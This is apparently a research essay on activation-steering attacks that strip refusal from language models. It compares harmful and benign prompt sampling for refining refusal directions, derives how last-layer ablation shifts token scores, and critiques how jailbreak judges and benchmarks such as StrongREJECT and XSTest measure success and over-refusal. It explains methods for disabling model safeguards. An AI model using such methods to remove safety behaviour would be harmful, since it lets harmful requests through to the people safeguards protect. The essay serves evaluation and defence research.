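On these figures, one faithful answer to a harmful prompt raises the odds as much as about 22 spoiled benign answers in a row. This supports Chen and colleagues' choice, but their claim that such a success shows the direction and strength to be right is too strong. If one candidate direction in 100 were sound, a single success would raise the probability that a given direction is sound from 1% to about 12%. Further successes would raise it again, but if the prompts were easy, the increase would be smaller than simple multiplication suggests.

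Failed samples are also informative. An unfaithful answer to a harmful prompt cuts the odds to about a third. Chen and colleagues agree that such failures are meaningful, because either the direction or the strength must be wrong. The answer does not show which. If the answer to a benign prompt survives steering, the odds halve, which is a larger change than a spoiled answer would cause.

Spoiled benign answers have low value almost entirely because random directions are assumed to spoil 80% of benign answers. If random directions spoiled only 10%, the ratio would be 9 instead of 1.1.

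### How often do random pushes spoil benign answers?

Small changes to a model's activations usually have little effect on its output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually shifts activations from one prompt's to another's and measures how the output changes. The output stayed nearly constant within large regions and changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Moving between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and in models trained for longer.

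A random push also tends to have less effect than an equally large push along a meaningful direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the model. In an example from Gemma-2-9B, at every angle, directions for wealth and gender had a larger effect than random ones in at least 63% of the 30 text snippets.

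They also compared single meaningful directions with mixtures of two. Let a and b be the amounts of each direction, as fractions of the amount that produces a large effect on its own. A mixture then produces a large effect when

|a|^p + |b|^p = 1

If p is 2, only the total size of the push matters, but if p is greater than 2, a mixture of two directions has to be larger than either direction alone to have the same effect. Across six models, p was about 2.3 for directions found by contrasting prompts and about 2 for random ones. At 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger (2^(1/2 − 1/2.3) ≈ 1.05). The experiments measured internal changes on five-token snippets. They show that some pushes do not disrupt a model, but they do not show how often a complete answer remains usable.

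Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, tested complete answers. They added random noise to the activations at every layer, which raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%. They also gave a reasoning model 15 competition mathematics problems. It solved 4 without noise, an average of 3.2 to 4.2 at the three lowest noise levels, and 0.8 to 1.8 at the three highest. Moderate noise did little damage to answers on this difficult benign task, but stronger noise did a lot. However, they drew new noise at each step, which may disrupt an answer less than pushing the activations repeatedly in one direction.

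The most direct evidence comes from *Genesis Steering*, which tests a random direction alongside directions built from safety data. The table shows the effect of adding each direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on 100 ordinary benign prompts. Every direction was added at the same strength, the highest the paper tested on benign prompts. One direction came from the refusal examples published with contrastive activation addition, and it controlled refusal poorly.

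| Direction added | Refused | Incoherent | Off-topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From WildGuardMix, a safety dataset | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| From the contrastive activation addition examples | 2% | 42% | 4% |
| Random | 1% | 8% | 1% |

The random direction spoiled at most 10% of the answers, not 80%. Even if every kind of bad answer counts, the WildGuardMix direction spoiled at least 95%, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 9.5. In Tülu-3-8B, another model built on the same base, the ratio was at least 14. Both ratios are close to the illustrative ratio for success on a harmful prompt.

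These results don't refute Chen and colleagues' argument, because the paper tested only one random direction on each model and steered at a single layer. Chen and colleagues steer hardened models at nearly every layer, where many small disturbances could add up, so steering in a random direction might spoil far more answers. But they don't report how often this happens, so the main premise of their argument is untested in their own setting.

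### Counting only refusals

In the row for the contrastive activation addition examples, the direction made as many as 48% of benign answers unfaithful but caused almost no refusals. When it was reversed at a still higher strength, the model complied with none of 100 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a public test set. Counting only refusals correctly identifies it as a poor refusal direction, while counting all unfaithful answers might make it look moderately effective.

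With this narrower target, the WildGuardMix direction had a likelihood ratio of 95 compared with the random one. This estimate is rough because the random direction's single refusal in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, which would reduce the ratio to about 19. Reversing the WildGuardMix direction at the same strength made Llama answer 83% of the StrongREJECT prompts, while the random direction made it answer 3%, a ratio of about 28. In this experiment, a benign prompt that the model refused was roughly as informative as a harmful prompt that it answered.

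Other researchers already use benign prompts in this way. Arditi and colleagues rejected any direction that could not induce refusal of benign requests, and Wang and colleagues require a direction both to cause a behaviour when added and to stop it when removed. *Genesis Steering* scores steerability as the unweighted average of two shares: the harmful prompts that steering makes the model answer and the benign prompts it makes the model refuse.

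However, a test that distinguishes a sound direction from a random one may not help improve a direction that already works. Two vectors built from different selections of the same examples made Tülu-3-8B answer 95% and 88% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. Both made it refuse 100% of the benign prompts it had previously answered, so only the harmful prompts showed which vector was better.

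On Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding pair of vectors scored 29% and 90% on harmful prompts, and 69% and 93% on benign ones. The vector that scored higher on harmful prompts also scored higher on benign ones, but by a smaller margin. These scores count a prompt if any tested strength changed the answer. Using a single, moderate strength might keep the benign scores below the maximum and make the difference between the vectors clearer.

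The best case for sampling harmful prompts may come from Chen and colleagues. They start from a direction that already has some effect, so they need samples that distinguish a good direction from a slightly better one. Refusing benign prompts may be too easy a test to tell the two apart.

### The practical reasons

Chen and colleagues rejected the narrower target because hardened models respond to forbidden prompts in different ways, so each would need its own judge. Such differences also appear in ordinary safety-tuned models. In Shahani and Scheutz's experiments, noise made most models produce more harmful text, but Qwen2.5 went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty answers. In *Genesis Steering*, the WildGuardMix direction made Llama refuse coherently, while at the same nominal strength 99% of Tülu's answers were both refusals and incoherent. Gibberish therefore indicated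 a poor direction in Llama but a strong refusal direction in Tülu.

Weaker steering can sometimes remove this ambiguity. At half the strength, none of Tülu's answers was incoherent, and the WildGuardMix direction still made it refuse 56% of benign prompts, compared with 1% for the random direction. Reducing the strength would not help with a model trained to respond with gibberish, so the objection remains strongest for the models that Chen and colleagues set out to attack.

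Their judge was also a problem because it tends to score successful answers to harmful prompts higher than good answers to benign prompts. A cutoff that works for one group would mislabel part of the other, so using both would require separate cutoffs. This is a reasonable argument for a simpler method, but it has no bearing on how much information the benign samples contain. An investigator could instead avoid needing a common scale by comparing each steered answer with the model's unsteered answer to the same prompt, as Dang and Ngo did.

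### Benign prompts in the initial contrast

Even if the steered samples include no benign prompts, the attack still depends on them, because the benign examples used to train the initial probe stay in the training data for every later version of the probe. All the faithful examples are benign at the start, so if the first steering attempts all fail, the training data still contains only benign examples of faithful activations.

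One of their tests shows how much these examples can contribute. They changed the judge's cutoff so that it labelled every steered answer unfaithful, which meant that every faithful example in the training data came from an unsteered benign prompt. On most models this clearly changed the results. But on one hardened version of Mistral, the refinement worked about as well as usual, because nearly all of that model's steered answers really were unfaithful. It did so by combining benign examples with failed harmful ones.

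The quality of the benign prompts also matters, because one that the model refuses is a misleading example of a faithful activation. R2D2 often fails to answer benign prompts, and discarding the ones it answered badly was among the changes that improved the attack.

Sampling only harmful prompts also leaves out information that more rounds cannot supply. Cohn and colleagues describe a learner whose initial random examples missed one of two separate regions with a positive label. It kept querying around the region it knew and had still not found the other after ten rounds. Chen and colleagues' method never samples a steered benign prompt, and it chooses the final direction only by results on harmful prompts. The chosen direction could therefore damage benign answers without the method detecting or correcting it, though this matters little if the only goal is to break refusal.

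### An experiment to decide the question

Chen and colleagues describe their choice as a compromise they had to make because of the limits of judges and the asymmetry between faithful and unfaithful answers. Their results show that harmful samples are enough for a strong attack, but they do not compare their choice with sampling benign prompts, so benign samples might still help.

A fair comparison would begin with the same initial direction and give each version of the method the same number of judged answers, since judging is the main cost. The versions would differ only in their steered samples:

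| Steered samples | What counts as a changed benign answer |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful prompts only | Not applicable |
| Benign prompts only | Any unfaithful answer |
| Benign prompts only | The model's usual response to forbidden requests |
| Half harmful, half benign | Any unfaithful answer |
| Half harmful, half benign | The model's usual response to forbidden requests |

People would label some of the answers to check that the judge was equally accurate for harmful and benign prompts. A different judge would then score the finished directions on new prompts of both kinds. The models should include both ordinary safety-tuned models and hardened ones, because the argument about different kinds of failure applies mainly to hardened models.

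The experiment would also need repeated runs with different training prompts. Chen and colleagues tested each model on 200 harmful prompts. If each answer either succeeded or failed, two versions with success rates near 70% would have to differ by about 9 points on one model for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Averaging over 12 models would reduce this to about 3 points at best, still more than the 2-point gain from sampling away from the boundary.

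Measuring the likelihood ratios first would take less work than the full comparison. The investigator would steer benign prompts along refined and random directions at the same set of strengths, then count refusals and other bad answers separately. If random directions spoiled nearly as many answers as refined ones at every useful strength, the asymmetry argument would hold for that model. If random directions left most answers intact, benign samples would be informative in principle, and the full comparison would show whether that information improves the direction. If the mixed samples helped only when the judge looked for the model's usual response to forbidden requests, the obstacle would be the broad definition of an unfaithful answer rather than the benign prompts themselves.

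## Why does steering change answers to benign prompts?

Ablation removes an activation's component along the steering direction. Many benign prompts have activations with such a component, even when nothing in the prompt calls for a refusal, so ablation changes them too. Dang and Ngo derived the exact effect for one case, ablation after a model's last layer.

### Ablation as a push on the vocabulary

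Let h be the activation after the last layer, u a direction of length 1, and s the strength of the edit. Ablation replaces h with

h′ = h − s(h·u)u

Setting s = 1 gives ordinary ablation, and a negative s amplifies the component along u.

Only two steps remain before the model picks a token. The model divides the activation by its overall size and multiplies each number by a fixed weight. It then multiplies the result by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The token scores are therefore

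ℓ(h) = √d · WGh / |h|

where d is how many numbers the activation has, |h| is its length, and G holds the fixed weights.

Now put h′ into this formula. If κ is the cosine between h and u, then h·u = |h|κ. The length |h| cancels, which leaves

ℓ(h′) = τ[ℓ(h) − s√d κ f], with f = WGu

The positive number τ corrects for the change in length. It multiplies every score equally, so it doesn't change which token scores highest.

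Dang and Ngo call f the footprint and κ the gate. The footprint has one number per token and is the same for every prompt. The gate varies with the activation and sets the size and sign of the change in token scores. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the refusal direction on harmful prompts lowers the scores of "I" and "Sorry" and raises the score of "Sure". In Gemma-2-9B, it lowers the scores of "I" and "immoral" but raises those of odd tokens such as "AnchorStyles" and "EconPapers".

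This example uses an invented three-token vocabulary, with √d = 10 and s = 1, and omits τ. The gate is 0.6 for the harmful prompt and 0.4 for the benign prompt.

| Token | Footprint | Harmful prompt, before → after | Benign prompt, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sorry" | 0.5 | 8 → 5 | 1 → −1 |
| "Sure" | −0.3 | 5 → 6.8 | 5 → 6.2 |
| "The" | 0 | 4 → 4 | 6 → 6 |

Steering changes the first token of the answer to the harmful prompt from "Sorry" to "Sure", as an attacker would want. It also changes the first token of the benign answer from "The" to "Sure", although the model would not have refused that prompt anyway. The benign answer would have kept its first word if its gate had been below about 0.33. Lowering s shrinks both pushes in the same proportion, so it does not change how strongly the edit acts on benign prompts relative to harmful ones.

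Dang and Ngo checked the formula on eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They predicted the first token of each steered answer from stored activations, then compared it with the token the running model produced. The prediction was right for 96.1% of prompts overall, and for at least 96.3% on every model except Gemma-2-9B, where it was right for 82.1%.

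The paper links this shortfall to Gemma's tendency to drop the refusal at the start of an answer and deflect the request later. But later deflection can't explain a wrong first token. A more likely cause is small numerical differences between the software that stored the activations and the software that generated the text, though the paper doesn't test this.

### Why the gate is not zero on benign prompts

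The gate is an angle measured from the origin, the point where every number in the activation is zero. Activations cluster around a point far from the origin, so they all share a large component.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measured this offset by averaging the activations of each of the 1,000 most common tokens. At GPT-2's last layer, the centre of these averages was 379 units from the origin, while the averages were typically 115 units from the centre. In Gemma-2, these distances were 424 and 281.

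The offset can hide what an investigator is looking for. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues averaged GPT-2-XL's activations separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. All three averages pointed most strongly to the same words, such as "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the average over general training text, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and the sports vector to "victorious".

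The difference in means cancels the offset in both averages only if harmful and benign activations lie equally far along the shared direction on average. Otherwise, the difference keeps a component along that direction. Ablation measures h·u from the origin, so this component picks up the full offset of every prompt, including benign ones.

To measure the problem, Dang and Ngo scale the benign activations to equal length, average them, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the shared direction m. The overlap of a steering direction with it is

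ω = |u·m|

The average gate on benign prompts has size λω, where λ is the average cosine between benign activations and m. If λ is zero, the average gate on these prompts is also zero.

In both toy models below, the first number lies along the shared direction and the second measures refusal.

| | Toy model A | Toy model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average benign activation | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Average harmful activation | (16, 8) | (4, 8) |
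| Difference in means, scaled to length 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Overlap | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gate on the average benign activation | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Gate on the average harmful activation | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The overlap is the same in both models, but ablation affects benign prompts differently. In model A, its effect on benign prompts is about two-thirds as strong as on harmful ones and in the same direction. In model B, its effect is stronger on benign prompts than on harmful ones and in the opposite direction, so if it makes refusal words less likely on harmful prompts, it makes them more likely on benign ones.

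Real models show both patterns. Gemma-2-9B resembles model A, with an average gate of 0.68 on harmful prompts and 0.44 on benign ones. Llama-3.1-8B resembles model B, with averages of 0.43 and −0.21, respectively. In Qwen2.5-7B, the benign gate is −0.02 because the overlap is 0.04.

The sign also helps explain why ablation sometimes barely affects refusal. Dang and Ngo argue that a direction of fixed length has a smaller refusal part if some of it points along the shared direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the shared part raised the average harmful gate from 0.32 to 0.58. With an overlap of 0.44, the fixed length accounts for only about 0.06 of that increase. The other 0.20 comes from the sign, because the shared part had been cancelling some of the refusal part.

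Overlap depends on both the model and the concept. In Qwen2.5-3B, the overlap is 0.125 for the refusal direction and 0.334 for the happiness direction.

### When the push overwhelms the answer

A push can change a few words or take over the text entirely. The collapse index compares the push with the differences between the model's own scores:

β = s√d |κ| σ_f / σ_ℓ

Here σ_f is the standard deviation of the footprint across the vocabulary, and σ_ℓ is the standard deviation of the unsteered scores. Suppose s = 1, √d = 60, σ_f = 0.08 and σ_ℓ = 4. A prompt with a gate of 0.7 has an index of 60 × 0.7 × 0.08 / 4 = 0.84, while one with a gate of 0.1 has an index of 0.12. Raising s to 1.5 would increase the first prompt's index to 1.26.

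When the index is small, steering mostly reorders tokens that already had similar scores. As the index approaches 1, the footprint starts to affect the output more than the prompt does. Because the footprint never changes, the same few tokens can get the highest scores at every step, and the text becomes repetitive.

Gemma-2-9B was the only model whose average index on harmful prompts exceeded 1, at 1.03. Half of its answers to those prompts degenerated, some into endless repetitions of "Here". The other combinations of model and direction all had an index of 0.90 or less, and on average only 0.6% of their answers degenerated.

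However, an index of 1 is not a sharp threshold. When Dang and Ngo weakened the edit on Gemma-2-9B to three-quarters strength, the index fell to about 0.77, but 20% of answers still degenerated. Gemma-2-2B had a higher index at full strength, 0.90, but only about 1% of its answers degenerated. The index is therefore more useful for predicting what happens as one model is steered harder than for predicting which of two models will collapse first.

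Gemma-2-9B had the highest index of the eight models on benign prompts, at 0.56. That is below the level at which its answers to harmful prompts mostly collapsed, but 73% of its answers to benign prompts still changed substantially.

### Measuring from benign activations

Measuring the gate from benign activations instead of from the origin removes most of this push on benign prompts. Dang and Ngo do so by taking the shared direction out of the steering direction, which brings the average benign index down to between 0.03 and 0.06 on every model. The effect on the answers themselves is smaller. The table gives the share of 100 benign answers that each version of ablation rewrote, by the string comparison described in the first section:

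| Model | Overlap | Measured from the origin | Measured from benign activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 35% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 68% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 88% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 46% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 44% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 73% | 33% |

Overlap predicted how many benign answers the correction preserved, with a rank correlation of 0.98. When Dang and Ngo repeated the analysis with directions for four emotions, the emotions with higher overlap also gained more from the correction in every model.

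But overlap doesn't predict how many answers ablation will rewrite. Qwen2.5-0.5B has almost no overlap, yet ablation rewrote 59% of its benign answers. The correction also left 71% of Gemma-2-2B's answers rewritten, even though the formula predicted that only about 4% of benign answers would start with a different token.

Most of the remaining changes must therefore begin after the first token. Even if the gate averages zero, it can still push individual tokens slightly, and an answer has many tokens that could change. If each of 256 tokens had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, at least one token would change in 72% of answers (1 − 0.995²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.72). The rest of the answer may then change too. How far it diverges probably depends on the model, which may be why the rewrite rates differ so much between models with similar overlap.

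### The affine account of refusal

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, had already argued that the origin is the wrong reference point. A linear function has no constant term, so a linear account of refusal treats a position of zero along the refusal direction as the absence of refusal. An affine function includes a constant, which lets the zero point be anywhere. Marshall and colleagues put it at the average benign activation, b:

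h′ = h − (h·u)u + (b·u)u

This gives every activation the same position along u as the average benign one. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) explain that this helps because harmless prompts may also contain a little of what the refusal direction encodes, which plain ablation deletes. *MidSteer* (2026) later showed that the standard way to erase a concept by steering is a special case of a more general affine method.

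In toy model A, the average benign activation (10, 0) has position 6 along u. Plain ablation moves it to (6.4, −4.8), while the affine edit leaves it at (10, 0).

Marshall and colleagues tested their affine edit on ten models, steering at one layer near the middle of each. It differed most clearly from plain ablation in a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Plain ablation made this model write nonsense, but the affine edit produced coherent text. In Llama 3 8B, the affine edit controlled refusal almost regardless of the prompt, but only when it moved activations somewhat beyond the benign and harmful averages. The benign average is therefore a better reference point than the origin, but refusal does not disappear exactly there.

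The affine edit keeps the original direction and moves the reference point, whereas Dang and Ngo change the direction. This difference matters for benign prompts that differ from the average. For example, a benign activation of (12, 0) in toy model A lies a little further than usual along the shared direction. The affine edit changes its position along u from 7.2 to 6, giving (11.28, −0.96). Ablating (0, 1), the direction without its shared part, leaves the activation unchanged.

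Dang and Ngo compared the two approaches at the last layer. In the two Llama models, the affine edit changed 72% to 73% of benign answers, while plain ablation changed 44% to 46%. Using benign activations as the reference can therefore make the side effect worse.

Steering changes answers to benign prompts partly because they took the benign average from the last token of the prompt but applied the edit to every token the model generated, where benign activations differ. To see how much this mattered, they divided the average gate on harmful text by the average size of the gate on benign text. For the affine edit on Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio rose from 3.2 to 14.8 when they took the benign average from generated text instead. Their own method had a ratio of 28.3. The comparison suggests that the benign average should come from the same kind of token that the edit changes, although it does not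 directly test Marshall and colleagues' method, which steers at a middle layer.

Benign prompts help to find a direction, and they also have to supply the reference point from which ablation measures it. When Dang and Ngo instead used the combined average of harmful and benign activations, the formula predicted a changed first token for at most 7% of harmful prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A combined average includes half of the difference between the groups, so removing it also removes some of the refusal signal.

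### Beyond the last layer

The formula is exact only because the token scores are all that comes after the last layer. No comparable formula exists for edits to earlier layers, because the layers that follow do not respond linearly to the edit. Most of the attacks described so far, including those of Arditi and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, edit earlier layers. Dang and Ngo's analysis also assumes that the edit removes a single direction and that the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

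The evidence about which models benefit is weaker than the proof because it comes from only eight models. Dang and Ngo developed the analysis on three of them, then recorded a prediction for each of the other five before generating any text. Four of the five predictions were right. For Gemma-2-2B, they predicted a stronger attack but found only that fewer benign answers were rewritten.

Similar algebra applies to steering that adds a fixed vector αv. At the last layer, this shifts the scores by α√d/|h| times the footprint of v. The shift depends on the prompt only through |h|, the length of its activation, so benign prompts get about the same shift as harmful ones unless their activations differ greatly in length.

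For earlier layers, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a measure of side effects that does not need an exact formula. If Δ is the change that steering makes to an activation, the collateral damage is

D = ΔᵀΣΔ

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. The measure makes changes expensive in directions where ordinary activations are large. Suppose that ordinary activations average (10, 0) and each number varies independently with variance 1. Moving an activation by 1 along the shared direction then costs 10² + 1 = 101, while moving it by 1 along the other direction costs only 1. A steering direction that overlaps the shared direction is therefore costly by this measure as well.

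In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison included different steering strengths. Stronger steering increases the measured damage and usually lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the edit's size would have a similar correlation with accuracy.

A better test is to reduce the damage and see whether accuracy improves. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method, which minimises the damage, with a simple rotation that treats all directions as equally damaging. Accuracy averaged over steering strengths differed by less than 0.4 points on each of four models, and was slightly higher with the rotation on two. The uneven spread of activations therefore explained little of the accuracy loss in this comparison.

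## Must an attack be tested on benign prompts?

Whether a steering attack must be tested on benign prompts depends on what the tester wants to show. Harmful prompts and a sound judge are enough to show that a steered model will produce harmful output. The tester also needs benign prompts to show that a defence works, or that steering removed refusal and left other behaviour intact.

### Showing that a model will produce harmful output

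Chen and colleagues test for the worst case, which is the highest harmfulness score a model can reach under fixed limits on the attacker. They study the model without the filters a product might put around it. On this view, a working answer to a harmful prompt counts as a successful attack even if the same steering ruins all the model's answers to benign prompts, such as requests for recipes or emails.

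I think an attack doesn't have to be tested on benign prompts to show that steering can make a model help with harmful requests. An attacker who also wants help with an email can switch the steering off for that request, so damage to benign answers hardly affects them. A tester who dismissed an attack because of that damage would understate the risk.

The claim still requires a comparison with the unsteered model, using the same harmful prompts and the same number of tries. If the tries are independent, a 1% chance of success per try becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success after 90 tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0%. With 100 answers per request, it was 50% according to a language model judge and 100% according to a search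 for refusal phrases. An attack that tries many directions or strengths on each prompt has the same advantage, so its success rate means little unless the number of tries is reported.

### How judges mislead

A judge that only looks for refusal phrases will count any answer without them as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared three judges on eight text-based attacks against three models. One of the attacks translates a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and then translates the answer back. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7% according to a language-model judge. It ranked first among the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English.

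The classifier's greater leniency does not fully explain why its results differed from the language model's. For an attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction, the classifier reported no successes in 150 cases, while the language model reported 56. Without human labels for these answers, we cannot tell which judge was more accurate.

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, found a similar gap in work closer to steering. He searched for text suffixes that reproduce the effect of a steering vector that weakens refusal. The suffixes usually stopped the model from using refusal phrases, but they were only partly successful according to the classifier published with *HarmBench* (2024). He also re-judged the outputs of an earlier, similar attack and found much lower success rates than its paper had reported, a difference he attributes to the choice of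 judge.

Judges can disagree about text that has collapsed under steering. Dang and Ngo compared two standard judges on 240 answers that Gemma-2-9B gave to harmful prompts after ordinary ablation. The HarmBench classifier labeled 1.7% of the 120 collapsed answers harmful, while Llama Guard 3 labeled 98.3% harmful. The two judges largely agreed on the 120 fluent answers.

This disagreement was large enough to change a conclusion. Llama Guard's ratings gave ordinary ablation an attack success rate of 64.8%, compared with 18.4% for the version that measures from benign activations, so the ordinary method seemed to be the stronger attack. When Dang and Ngo counted every collapsed answer as a failure, the rates became 15.8% and 17.3%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

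The judges probably disagree because they have different instructions. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the answer carries out the requested behaviour, and its instructions exclude vague or minimal examples. Llama Guard classifies a response as safe or unsafe, and the harmful request before the gibberish may influence the result. Dang and Ngo don't test this explanation.

Their fluency check compresses each answer of at least 200 bytes and flags it if the result is less than a fifth of the original size. Ordinary prose of that length shrinks to about half. The check catches loops such as "Here Here Here", but it would pass a string of unrelated words, which doesn't compress well. It would also pass an off-topic answer in good English, so a fluency check cannot replace a judge that reads for content.

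Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of answers as successes and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success on 63% of prompts after 100 tries, even if the model never produces anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that such errors accumulate and that judges become less reliable on answers produced by jailbreaks or by unfamiliar models.

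The risk is greater when researchers use the judge's scores to improve the attack, since the attack may end up fitted to that judge's scoring. Chen and colleagues used one judge to refine their steering direction, then scored the finished attack with that judge and two others. They chose these three judges because all of them give higher scores to helpful answers rather than only checking for refusal.

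### What StrongREJECT measures

Two of those three judges come from StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It consists of 313 harmful prompts and a method for scoring the answers. The prompts cover six categories that major providers all prohibit. A person with internet access could answer each one within an hour, which makes it possible to check the quality of a model's answer. Some older sets include prompts that nobody could answer, or that models answer without a jailbreak.

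The judge first decides whether the model refused. It then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal scores 0. An answer that is neither specific nor convincing also scores 0.

Souly and colleagues compared automated scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average. The StrongREJECT judge overestimated it by 0.01, and a smaller model trained to imitate that judge underestimated it by 0.02. The HarmBench classifier also had a bias of about 0.01. The phrase search's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the StrongREJECT judge.

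All of these answers came from text-based jailbreaks, so the check doesn't establish how accurate the judge is on steered answers, which may fail in other ways. It also doesn't cover other models given the same judging instructions. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues gave those instructions to Qwen3-30B, and point out that the original accuracy figures don't apply to it.

Later papers also turn the scores into success rates differently. Suppose an answer gets 4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness, which rescales to 0.75. Chen and colleagues average the scores, so this answer adds 0.75 to the total. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a success. *STACK* (2025), a study of attacks on models with added safeguards, requires 5 out of 5 on both ratings, so the same answer would fail. Success rates from these papers are not comparable, even though all used StrongREJECT's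 instructions.

A low score may mean that the model is unwilling to help or that the attack has damaged its ability to help. Souly and colleagues separated these causes by removing willingness as a factor. They applied jailbreaks to harmful prompts sent to Dolphin, a model without safety tuning, and to multiple-choice questions from MMLU sent to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to damage the answers most.

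That damage is smaller in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using five benchmarks made up mostly of biology questions. Under the jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Most of these jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher that the model has to decode. Steering requires no decoding, so it could affect performance quite differently, and a tester has to measure the effect directly.

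Even someone who only cares about harmful output can use benign questions to help explain why an attack failed, although these questions cannot show that an attack succeeded.

### Showing that steering removed refusal selectively

An attack is selective if the model stops refusing harmful prompts and otherwise behaves as before. Testing on harmful prompts can show only whether the model stops refusing. As the previous section explained, ablation also changes the model's activations on benign prompts, so the tester has to check whether its answers to those prompts changed too.

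Many papers use MMLU for this check, but it can miss large changes because the model's chosen letter can stay the same while most of its prose changes. In Dang and Ngo's experiments, no version of ablation moved any model's MMLU accuracy by more than 0.7 points. One of those ablations rewrote 88% of Gemma-2-2B's benign answers, yet the model's MMLU accuracy rose from 56.4% to 57.1%.

Most of the rewritten answers that MMLU did not detect were no worse, but in one case it missed a real loss in quality. On Gemma-2-9B, the affine edit left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, at 70.0% compared with 69.8% without steering. But when a judge compared the steered and unsteered answers to benign prompts, it preferred the unsteered answer in 28% of comparisons and the steered one in only 4.5%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, which require written working, also barely changed on this model, going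 from 84% to 83%.

Comparing free-form answers in pairs is therefore a better test of selectivity. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so Dang and Ngo presented each pair in both orders and recorded a preference only when the two verdicts agreed, and a tie otherwise, which makes the test cautious.

Testing for over-refusal requires its own prompts, because a model may answer every ordinary instruction and still refuse safe prompts that sound dangerous. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote *XSTest* for this purpose. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as figures of speech ("kill time"), violence in video games and questions about historical events. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts.

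The researchers sorted the answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which the model both refuses and helps. With its original system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 22%. Mistral 7B without safety instructions refused almost no safe prompts, but it also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested.

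A model that answers everything gets a perfect score on XSTest's safe prompts, which is why Röttger and colleagues also included unsafe ones. A successful steering attack produces such a model, so a low refusal rate on the safe prompts is expected and is weak evidence that the attack was selective. A high rate would be more informative, because it would show that steering had moved the refusals to the wrong prompts instead of removing them.

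XSTest also doesn't measure answer quality. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. In later papers, Dang and Ngo use the safe half of the prompts to measure over-refusal when they strengthen refusal, and Tsatsos uses both halves to train and test probes. Neither use measures answer quality.

### Three attacks with the same success rate

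The figures below are invented. Three steered versions of a model each receive 100 harmful prompts. The judge misclassifies collapsed text as harmful, so all three versions get the same attack success rate.

| Measurement | Unsteered | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, all answers | 5% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Attack success, fluent answers only | 5% | 78% | 30% | 78% |
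| MMLU accuracy | 64% | 64% | 63% | 64% |
| Benign answers worse than unsteered | – | 6% | 8% | 35% |
| Benign answers better than unsteered | – | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 10% | 3% | 2% | 40% |

All three attacks produce harmful output. Even Model B gives 30 fluent harmful answers, which is enough to show that the model can be made to give them. Reporting its success rate as 80% would still be wrong, because 50 of the answers counted as successes are gibberish.

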